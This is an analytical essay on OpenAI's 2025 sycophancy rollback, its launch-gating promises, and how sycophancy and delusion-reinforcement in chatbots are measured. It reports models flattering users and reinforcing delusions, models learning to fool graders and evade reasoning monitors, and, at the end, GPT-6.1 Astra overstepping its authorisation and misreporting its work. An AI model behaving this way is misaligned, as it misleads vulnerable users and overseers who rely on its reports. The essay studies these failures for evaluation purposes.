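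Stronger evidence may exist inside OpenAI. If the company assigned users to HH at random in its A/B test, as is usual, it could check whether they later showed more signs of distress in their conversations than users who had kept GG. A small trial might miss the effect, because such signs are rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If HH raised a similar rate by a fifth, to 0.084 percent, detecting the increase reliably would take roughly 600,000 people in each group. The full release reached far more people than that, and free users returned to GG before paying users did, which allows another comparison, though not a randomized one. No analysis of either kind is public.

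### The faults that withdrawal can catch

The April withdrawal worked because circumstances were unusually favorable. Ordinary questions exposed the fault, the people who saw it found it ridiculous enough to post, and OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and had an older version ready. Even so, users had four or five days to act on the update's advice.

The same safeguard works poorly against a fault that people enjoy. The March emails to Altman came from people thrilled with ChatGPT, and a company that only tracked complaints would have counted them as praise. GG's milder flattery never provoked a backlash like the one against HH, although OpenAI's chief executive had called it excessive. This is a serious weakness for a model that answers hundreds of millions of people, because a slight tendency to agree may do more harm over 100 days than an absurd one does over four.

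Users also can't report faults they don't notice. Someone who asks for a piece of code may never learn that it is insecure, and someone who gets one-sided advice about a divorce doesn't see the advice a better model would have given. The developer has to look for such faults itself. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model, meant to improve the length of the model's answers, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI didn't need a public outcry to find this problem, but its monitoring could only find problems it had been built to flag.

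Delay also makes withdrawal harder. HH was available for less than a week, so few people had time to become attached to it. By August 2025, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months, and removing it carried its own risk. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who had an AI companion on GPT-4o, told the Wall Street Journal that the emotional cost of the final retirement could lead to suicides. OpenAI published a help document to prepare users for the change. If a company catches a fault before release, it doesn't have to weigh the harm of keeping the model against the harm of removing it.

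OpenAI can't withdraw some of its models. On August 5, 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. If one of these models flattered its users as HH did, OpenAI couldn't change the system prompt on those machines or restore an earlier version. It could publish a better model and ask people to switch, but existing copies would keep working.

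## The promise to make behavior launch-blocking

OpenAI's central promise after the rollback was about catching faults before release. Its first post-mortem had dealt mainly with feedback, training and personalization. On May 2, OpenAI promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", weighing both numbers and human judgment. Its safety review would formally consider behavior issues, such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as blocking concerns.

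OpenAI then conceded that it couldn't yet quantify behavioral problems perfectly, but committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. A proxy measurement estimates something that is hard to measure directly. For example, a count of compliments could be used to estimate how honest a model's feedback is.

Sycophancy isn't among the four examples, though it presumably falls under personality. OpenAI said separately that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. The promise applies to each launch, so it covers routine updates like the one in April as well as new models.

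OpenAI made several supporting promises:

- In some cases, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and give direct feedback before launch.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

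### What a release gate needs

A promise to block launches works only if the company can tell when it applies. Suppose again that a team gives a new model a thousand mediocre outlines and counts the replies that hide the weaknesses. To turn that count into a working gate, the team needs five things:

- **A measured quantity:** the share of replies that hide the main weakness.
- **A threshold or comparison**, fixed before anyone sees the result: say, at most 10 percent of replies, and at most 2 points more than the current model.
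- **Someone who decides:** a named person who receives the result and approves or stops the launch.
- **A rule for overriding:** who may release a model that fails, and what they must write down first.
- **A record outsiders can check:** the score, the limit and any override, published with the release.

The fixed limit matters because a comparison with the current model can't catch slow drift. If each of GPT-4o's five major updates had increased the share of flattering replies by 2 percentage points, that share would have risen from 5 to 15 percent without any update failing the comparison.

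The table compares OpenAI's May 2 promise with its Preparedness Framework, the policy it already had for severe risks.

| Part of the gate | Promise of May 2, 2025 | Preparedness Framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Unspecified proxy measurements and qualitative signals | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Threshold or comparison | None | Two danger levels described in words, plus test scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached them |
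| Who decides | "We" | The chief executive or a person he designates, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Rule for overriding | Good A/B results don't rule out a block, but OpenAI set no other rule | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and OpenAI's board of directors can reverse leadership's decision |
| Record for outsiders | Known limitations in release notes, but no record of the decision | Results and reasoning for major deployments, which OpenAI may redact |

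The promise might not have stopped HH, the April update that prompted it. HH did well in evaluations and an A/B test, though some testers felt that it was slightly off. Under the new rule, their unease is a legitimate reason to stop a launch, but OpenAI didn't specify how many testers must object or how strongly. OpenAI can't have meant that any complaint would block a model, since somebody probably dislikes something about every version. Someone therefore has to judge whether the objections are strong enough, and that person could still have launched HH by deciding that "slightly off" was too weak.

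Because of the promise, a decision-maker at OpenAI who answers testers' concerns only by pointing out that users like the model, as the company did in April, is now breaking a public commitment.

### Why a sycophantic model passes the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) nine days before it began rolling out HH. The framework has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases such a model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development.

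Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, and can do so without the group, which OpenAI writes cannot "filibuster". This review process is more complete than the one promised in May, but it also has gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, points out that the policy contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in system cards.

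HH could have gone through this process without raising a concern. The framework probably didn't apply to it, because OpenAI applies it to incremental updates only when their capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. HH was supposed to be somewhat better at science and math and to have a more intuitive personality.

Full testing would have made little difference. OpenAI's testers try to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of a model, so they use its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can help build a weapon, but it can't show how the model treats an ordinary user who asks about an outline. A flattering model would get the same score as a candid one with the same knowledge of biology.

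OpenAI could not easily have added sycophancy to its tracked categories either. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has shown that sycophancy caused harm on that scale, though in a product as large as ChatGPT it conceivably could. If one in 100,000 of its 500 million weekly users came to grave harm, that would be 5,000 people. Even then, sycophancy would be a poor fit for "instantaneous or irremediable", because the harm builds up over many conversations and OpenAI can withdraw the model in the meantime.

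The April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The timing looks bad, although the old category would probably have missed HH too, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can change someone's mind, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what the person already thinks. The greater weakness was that OpenAI relied on the Model Spec without a launch test for its rule against sycophancy.

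In an appendix to the framework, OpenAI lists something close to sycophancy, "lying to the user to appease them," as a sign that a model doesn't reliably follow its users' instructions or goals. But this matters only when OpenAI relies on a High-capability model's good behavior as a safeguard against severe harm. OpenAI wrote at the time that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, so it had no reason to apply this test to GPT-4o.

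OpenAI deliberately set the bar this high so that the gravest risks would get the most attention, and it left lesser harms to its other safety work. This division was reasonable, but it meant that protection against lesser harms depended on that other work. In May, OpenAI admitted that its review of general model behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the risks it tracked.

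### The reception and the record since

Willison had found OpenAI's first post-mortem thin, but he was delighted with the May 2 post and compared it to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) made the same comparison and praised the company's transparency. The praise was deserved, since much of what outsiders know about the launch decision comes from OpenAI's post. But engineers usually give each fix in a post-mortem an owner and a deadline, and OpenAI gave neither.

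In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law asked what performance threshold the April update had needed to meet and who was accountable for authorizing it. It noted that OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification of them. Readers can partly check the supporting promises against the company's release notes and later announcements.

OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce small changes. In August 2024, it had described a GPT-4o update as "bug fixes and performance improvements", and Interconnects called the April 2025 update the company's "least transparent release in a while". Later entries in OpenAI's model release notes are more informative. In January 2026, the company announced a change to the personality instructions in GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt. In March 2026, it reported reducing teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…"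 in GPT-5.3 Instant.

An exception came on January 10, 2026, when OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer at two of its settings. OpenAI explained the change in a February 4 entry in the notes. It had shortened the "Extended" setting by accident, and it restored that setting after 25 days. It made the intended cuts because it observed that users prefer faster responses. That may have been a good reason, but a preference for speed can't show whether the answers got worse.

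OpenAI did less to keep its promise about known limitations. It included a section on them in its June 7, 2025 entry on voice mode, warning of lower audio quality and hallucinated sounds resembling ads or background music. Three days later, the entry on o3-pro listed features that the model lacked. The entries for later ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, have no section on limitations. Some link to longer posts that may include warnings, but the notes themselves describe improvements and include little about what might go wrong.

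There is no public evidence that OpenAI ran the opt-in alpha phase. The company's model release notes through August 2026 don't mention one, but they cover what has shipped, so a small trial with volunteers might not appear there. OpenAI also promised the phase only "in some cases".

OpenAI also hasn't shown that its testers have more influence than before. In March 2026, it wrote that problems of tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks, which is close to the lesson it drew from HH. But it credited the improvements in GPT-5.3 Instant to user feedback and didn't mention the testers. The notes cover only models that shipped, so they can't show how often the testers stopped a release.

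The evidence on evaluations is better. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it felt too formal. In its announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), the company claimed that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous personality. OpenAI had therefore tested a personality change for sycophancy against the model in use, which it hadn't done in April. It published no figures with the announcement, so outsiders couldn't tell what the tests covered or how large a rise they could have detected.

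OpenAI's launch checks evidently left some things out. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced two tests, one for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one for conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Neither test existed when OpenAI launched the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant, which was probably the warmer version, judging by the date. OpenAI later ran both tests on that version and compared it with the October 3 update. The scores are the share of responses that didn't break OpenAI's policies.

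| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

More than three months after promising to make behavior launch-blocking, OpenAI released a default model without dedicated tests for two of the harms that had made sycophancy a safety concern. It deserves credit for later building those tests and for publishing low scores for a model it had already released.

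In a later post on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also reported that responses with at least one factual error were about 68 percent less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant on a set of financial, medical and legal prompts. This relative figure shows improvement but not whether the remaining error rate is acceptable, because a fall from 50 to 16 percent and a fall from 5 to 1.6 percent are both 68 percent reductions.

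### Would thresholds help?

Critics can reasonably object that a promise without thresholds doesn't constrain OpenAI. If the company never specifies how much flattery is too much, it can launch any model and truthfully say it considered the issue. Employees who object to a launch would have no agreed figure to cite, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the company broke its promise.

The October 3 update shows why OpenAI might still resist fixed limits. The hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, rose from 49 to 52 percent, which is probably more than noise with that many questions. Hallucination is one of the four concerns that OpenAI had promised to consider launch-blocking. A strict rule against getting worse would have stopped an update that made ChatGPT much safer for people in distress. Releasing it was very likely right, but OpenAI reported the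 higher rate without explaining how it had weighed it against the gains. If the rule had allowed overrides with a written reason, OpenAI could have released the same model on the same day.

A pass mark for a poorly measured trait can also be arbitrary. OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The August score of 27.3 percent doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed in nearly three-quarters of real conversations with people showing signs of psychosis, and it's unclear what a required score of 90 percent would mean for users. Comparisons between versions probably favor the newer one, because the test concentrates on its predecessors' mistakes.

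Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, reaching a preset test score doesn't decide anything alone. It prompts the Safety Advisory Group to consider the other evidence, and the group can ask for a closer study. OpenAI could treat a sycophancy score the same way. A rise of more than 2 points, for example, would require someone to read a sample of the replies before launch. The exact threshold would matter less, because setting it slightly wrong would add a day of reading rather than cancel a release.

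Gaming is harder to prevent. Adler told Goldman that a developer who trains a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". A gate could have the same effect if engineers kept adjusting a model until it passed. They would remove only the flattery that the test detects, and people would trust the good score. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the gate's prompts out of training and replacing them regularly. It can also run the new prompts on the old model, as OpenAI did in October, to keep the scores comparable. The developer can still publish the score and the limit, so that outsiders can check its decision against both without seeing the prompts.

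Adler blamed the mismatch between HH and OpenAI's Spec on the difficulty of aligning a model to "the precise values you want". No launch rule can remove that difficulty. If he is right, OpenAI will keep producing models that are better at science or coding but worse at telling users the truth, as HH appeared to be. People who want to release such a model can point to real improvements, and they will find it easier to dismiss a tester's unease than to override a limit the company set before seeing the results.

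## Measuring sycophancy well enough to block a release

A limit on sycophancy can stop a launch only if the company trusts its measurement of sycophancy. The first sycophancy scores after OpenAI's promise appeared three months later, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 7, 2025).

### The first published scores

OpenAI measured sycophancy in two ways, one of which was an offline test. It gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad reply. Lower scores on this test are better.

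| Model | Role | Offline score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The previous default | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | The fast model that succeeded it | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | A slower model that reasons before it answers | 0.040 |

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of the replies users received during early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. The offline score had fallen by a similar 64 percent.

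In the April A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings and usage, both of which flattery can raise. The online measurement avoids this weakness because the company grades the replies directly, so a user's pleasure at being praised doesn't improve the model's score.

But OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a weak baseline, the most recent GPT-4o. If the release notes are complete, that was GG, the version that Altman had called too sycophantic. A score for HH would have been more informative, but the card doesn't include one. Hardly anyone disputes that HH flattered too much, so a good test should rate it clearly worse than GG. If HH had scored 0.15, the test would have failed to detect a difference that users noticed almost immediately.

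The numbers are also hard to interpret. The 0.145 could be the share of replies that a grader judged sycophantic, which would mean GPT-4o failed on about one test message in seven. It could also be an average severity, in which case GPT-4o might have flattered slightly in most of its replies. OpenAI didn't describe the grader, the number of messages or the margin of error, and it didn't specify a score that would have blocked GPT-5's release.

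The same card has more detail on factual errors. People independently checked claims extracted by an automated grader and agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Sycophancy is harder to check this way, because two careful readers may disagree about whether praise was deserved. A published agreement rate would at least show how often readers disagree.

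### When the test is also the reward

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, grading the model's replies in conversations typical of real traffic. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the published results. If it did, training had already pushed the model toward replies that this grader scores well.

A model trained this way may keep flattering people in ways the grader misses. Adler had worried about this in April. In a passage on deception in the same card, OpenAI describes the general risk that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

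Suppose a hypothetical grader catches 90 percent of obvious flattery but only 20 percent of subtle flattery. The score could then diverge widely from the model's behavior.

| | Obvious flattery | Subtle flattery | Real total | Total the grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| After training | 1 | 11 | 12 | 3.1 |

The reported rate falls by 69 percent, the same drop that OpenAI found among free users, while the real rate falls by 20 percent.

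Nothing shows that this happened with GPT-5, and training against sycophancy is a sensible thing to do. The difficulty is that a score used in training can't also serve as the main evidence that the training worked. OpenAI or an outside group could look for the gap in several ways:

- People who don't know which model wrote a reply could grade a sample, including replies that the automated grader passed. Their verdicts would show how much it misses.
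- The model could answer questions with a checkable answer after the user has suggested a wrong one. However subtle the agreement, the answer comes out wrong.
- Testers could plant a serious flaw in a business plan and count the replies that mention it. A flattering reply can be tactful and restrained and still fail.
- The company could score successive versions from training with both the training grader and an independent one. If the first score keeps improving while the second stalls, the model is learning to satisfy the grader.

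### Tests for emotional reliance and delusions

The sycophancy test didn't cover emotional dependency or mental distress, which had also worried OpenAI in May. In the August card, the company said that both were hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare. It published its first tests for them, one on emotional reliance and one on mental health, in October 2025. The October 3 version of GPT-5 Instant did far better on both tests than the August 15 version.

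In these tests, a language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October update and estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent.

A pass-or-fail check against a policy works better for grave failures than for everyday flattery. A reply that calls a mediocre outline "amazing" probably breaks no policy, so it would pass. A sycophancy score, in turn, can miss grave failures. OpenAI published a good sycophancy score of 0.052 for gpt-5-main on August 7, but the version it released eight days later failed nearly three-quarters of the mental health cases. Although OpenAI had chosen those cases for their difficulty, a low sycophancy score is evidently a poor guide to how a model will treat someone with delusions.

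Clinicians testing ChatGPT by hand also found serious faults. Macao News (2025), citing the Guardian, reports that researchers at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK played characters with different conditions in the free version of ChatGPT-5. The chatbot handled milder problems well, but in more serious cases it failed to identify risky behavior or challenge delusional beliefs. These failures count against OpenAI's October scores only if the researchers tested the October version.

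The subjects of the two tests did become a regular part of OpenAI's safety testing. By July 2026, OpenAI was testing mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with simulated users who respond to what the model writes, explaining in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that models had reached the ceiling on some of its earlier tests. Every reply in the conversation is scored in the new tests, but only the last in the standard ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed emotional reliance among six categories in tests for users under 18, and the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six.

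OpenAI reports these results as a share of replies, which can make a long conversation look safer than it is. According to Digital Trends, the company's newer models followed its policies in roughly 99 percent of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. If failures were independent, 82 percent of 20-reply conversations would have no failures with the newer models, compared with 5 percent with the earlier one. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real shares would be higher. If OpenAI also reported the share of conversations without any failure, readers would not have to estimate it.

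### Sycophancy in the system cards of 2026

OpenAI has given ordinary flattery less public attention than emotional reliance. The July card for GPT-5.6 describes no sycophancy test in its sections on model safety, health and hallucination. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which accompanied a new default model for ChatGPT's free users, don't describe one either, and neither does the model safety section of the Astra card. These sections therefore don't show whether the score of 0.052 has since gone up or down.

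OpenAI may well have run a sycophancy test on all of these models. In May 2025 it promised to add such tests to its deployment process, but it didn't promise to publish the results. A published score would have been most useful for the August release, because that release, like the April 2025 update, replaced the model that most people get by default.

The July card does include tests involving a user's opinion, but they measure whether a monitor can detect the opinion's influence from the model's written reasoning alone, rather than sycophancy itself. In these tests, a user suggests an answer to a moral question or a patient offers a diagnosis. OpenAI found that on some of the moral questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that the suggestion had influenced its conclusion, which made the influence harder to detect. On the health questions, it more often made the connection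 explicit. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore not a dependable way to catch subtle agreement.

OpenAI has also built a new benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts. Digital Trends reports that it tests whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognizes urgency and encourages people to seek human help. It includes everyday conversations about relationships and stress, where too much agreement could reinforce a user's unhealthy assumptions. These conversations are closer than the October tests to the case of the friend whose chatbot confirmed every negative thought about a partner.

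### What outside researchers found

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* is the most detailed independent comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. It also found that models behave differently in ChatGPT and through the API. The study used 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and homemade scientific theories. Kimi K2, another company's model, played the user for 20 turns. In the ChatGPT tests, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two assistants graded each reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy and reinforcing a delusion. They rated the strength of each behavior they found from 1 to 3.

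In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, escalated less, and reinforced fewer delusions. This is some evidence against the worry that training had merely hidden the flattery, because the graders were independent of OpenAI's reward signal. It isn't decisive, because the graders' instructions described sycophancy as "overt praise or sycophancy", so they could have missed subtler flattery.

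GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn and was more likely to show sycophancy than to push back. The average counts strong or repeated flattery more than once, so it doesn't mean that nearly every reply was sycophantic. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual turns. That is enough agreement to detect a threefold difference between models, but too little for a release gate that depends on a difference of a few percent.

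The researchers also compared their early October API results with those from a mid-August project that used the same opening messages. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the API's model name hadn't changed. OpenAI's October 3 update is a likely explanation, since this version of the API is supposed to match ChatGPT. If so, the reversal independently supports the jump in OpenAI's own mental health scores. It also shows that a passing score applies to one version of a model, so a company has to repeat the test after each update.

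*DelusionEval* (2026) measures narrower behaviors linked to delusions, which helps show what has improved. The table gives the percentage of replies with each behavior.

| Behavior | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | 64.3 | 88.6 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
| Claims of grand significance | 23.6 | 45.1 | 6.7 | 22.3 |
| Dismissing counterevidence | 0.8 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

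Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, affirmation fell by 30 percent and claims of grand significance fell by 85 percent. A single sycophancy score would blend the two, even though telling someone that their theory will change the world is much more dangerous than encouraging them. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, affirmed users about as often as GPT-5.4 does, so GPT-4o's rate wasn't normal for its time. But the test conversations come from only 18 people, and the percentages can't be read as rates for ordinary users.

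Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends' summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The summary gives no figures and doesn't describe the method, so the result agrees with the general direction of the other studies but adds little evidence.

### Conversations that build up over time

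HH's sycophancy was evident in a single reply, but many of the most serious cases developed over weeks of conversation. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in summer 2025, models tended to resist a simulated user's delusions at first but encourage them a few turns later.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an earlier conversation affects a chatbot's replies. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end of the 116-turn conversation, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was keeping a log with Lee of evidence for the simulation. The researchers then gave five models the same test prompts, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. Human raters scored the replies on ten kinds of risky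 or protective behavior.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well, and a longer history made them intervene more firmly. A test without history would have underestimated how dangerous the first group was and how safe the second was.

In this study, problems appeared in both of the older OpenAI models, and neither was the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o, released in May 2024, so its failures can't be due to anything OpenAI changed in 2025. The chatbot that became Anima was GPT-5 Instant, used in ChatGPT in September 2025, the successor that had scored nearly three times better than GPT-4o for sycophancy. A researcher was steering that conversation, so it shows only that such a spiral was possible, not how often users fell into one.

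Researchers have no perfect way to simulate a long conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent the same 30 messages, each standing for one day, to fifteen models. This gives every model the same test, but the imaginary user's messages don't change in response to the model's replies. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message, and a scorer has to decide whether that was the safest response or abandoned a person in crisis.

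A simulated user may not react as a person would. In one conversation from *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, all while still chatting with GPT-5. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. A grader who counted referrals to human help would have scored this as a success.

### Finding rare failures before release

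Sycophancy takes little data to measure when it is common. If an update raised the share of sycophantic replies from 5 to 10 percent, about 430 replies from each version would usually be enough to detect the change.

Failures that affect few people are much harder to find. Suppose that a fault occurs at a rate $p$ and that a team checks $n$ independent samples without finding it. The team can rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence once

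$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* puts this at some 560,000 people. To rule out a fault that occurs at the same rate, a team would need about 4,300 independent samples without a single occurrence. Messages within a conversation are not independent, so 4,300 messages from a few dozen long conversations would not be enough.

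The 0.07 percent figure measures the share of users, not how often the model makes mistakes, so the real task is usually harder. If a model responded badly to one in five of these people, the fault would affect 0.014 percent of all users, and ruling it out would take about 21,400 samples. The 0.07 percent estimate is also uncertain. Nicholls and colleagues point out that definitions are broad and that some people have delusions whether or not they use a chatbot.

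A team that tests only with people who show such signs needs far fewer conversations. For a failure rate of one in five, 14 such conversations without a failure would be enough. This is a good reason to build tests from difficult cases, as OpenAI does, but those tests can't show how often failures will occur in real use.

The grader's mistakes also matter more when the fault is rare. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of good replies, a random sample of 4,300 will produce about 43 false alarms and, at a failure rate of 0.07 percent, perhaps three real failures. Somebody has to read all the flagged replies, because a company that trusted the automated count would think the fault was about fifteen times as common as it was.

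OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate, before launch, how often a new model will give bad replies in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Because the researchers sample the conversations at random from the traffic they study, the share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to the company's other checks.

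The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Before checking the outcomes for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues aimed to find any new kind of misbehavior that occurred in at least 0.003 percent of cases. By the formula above, that takes about 100,000 samples. When the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, barely better than chance.

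The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. They were usually within a factor of two to five, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. In the worst case, the researchers predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. The method also covers only one new reply, so it can't show how a user would have responded or how the conversation would have continued. The study is also limited for this purpose because it included only OpenAI's reasoning models, and HH was not one.

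Even so, the method would have suited the April update well. OpenAI could have taken a sample of conversations with GG, had HH write the next reply in each, and compared how often the two versions flattered the user. OpenAI would have seen how HH replied to ordinary people with ordinary outlines, without showing those replies to any users.

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast that replies breaking its mental health policy would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. It treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 percent of the time. It didn't correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change would be expected to show a significant one by chance. The forecast is useful, but a fall this small is weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

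Measurements before and after release can also disagree. In August 2026, OpenAI found that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but online experiments showed no increase in bad responses. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the online experiments may have been too small to reveal a rare failure. OpenAI gave no sample size with this finding.

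### The cost of overcorrection

A model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on most sycophancy tests, so reducing measured sycophancy does not always improve a model. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after strong complaints from users that GPT-5 was cold.

Testing for overcorrection requires a second set of prompts, in which the user is right. Suppose users are wrong in 50 of 1,000 conversations. The current model agrees with 5 of the 50 users who are wrong and contradicts 19 of the 950 who are right. A stricter candidate agrees with 2 of the users who are wrong but contradicts 95 of those who are right.

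| Model | Agrees with a mistaken user | Contradicts a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 5 | 19 |
| Stricter candidate | 2 | 95 |

On a test in which every user is mistaken, the candidate cuts sycophancy by 60 percent. In use, it prevents three bad agreements and adds 76 needless arguments. That is worthwhile only if a bad agreement does more than 25 times as much harm as a needless argument. A bad agreement might do that much harm when someone has stopped taking medication, but it almost certainly doesn't when someone is discussing a film. A company may therefore need different limits for different subjects.

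OpenAI already uses a two-sided test for refusals. For Astra, OpenAI compared how safely the model handles harmful requests with how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and reported improvement on both. It also found that Astra was less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. A similar comparison for sycophancy would show whether engineers had reduced flattery by making the model argumentative.

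A test should measure tone separately from agreement, because a model can disagree kindly or agree coldly. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study found the assistant that put accuracy first less respectful than the others, so candor and warmth may be somewhat in tension. But Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models often drew on the relationship already established with Lee, taking responsibility for earlier missteps so that he wouldn't experience the change of course as a betrayal. A test that treated every warm phrase as sycophancy would have penalized those replies.

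## Release decisions made on behavior since 2025

OpenAI has publicly stopped one launch because of a model's behavior. On September 28, 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests showed that the model overstepped its instructions and misreported its own work. No public report describes OpenAI stopping a launch because a model was sycophantic or had the wrong personality.

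OpenAI builds many candidates for an update and may have rejected some for flattery without disclosing it. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because the company discussed its decision with the Wall Street Journal.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Astra models can work as agents that plan a task and carry it out themselves with software tools. OpenAI intended to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where it would take on harder tasks with less human help.

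*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also didn't quite meet the bar in how it told users what work it had done.

The first fault, according to Digital Trends, is that the model could keep pursuing a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. The second is that it didn't accurately disclose its actions in some tests. Rai reports that it showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behavior than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

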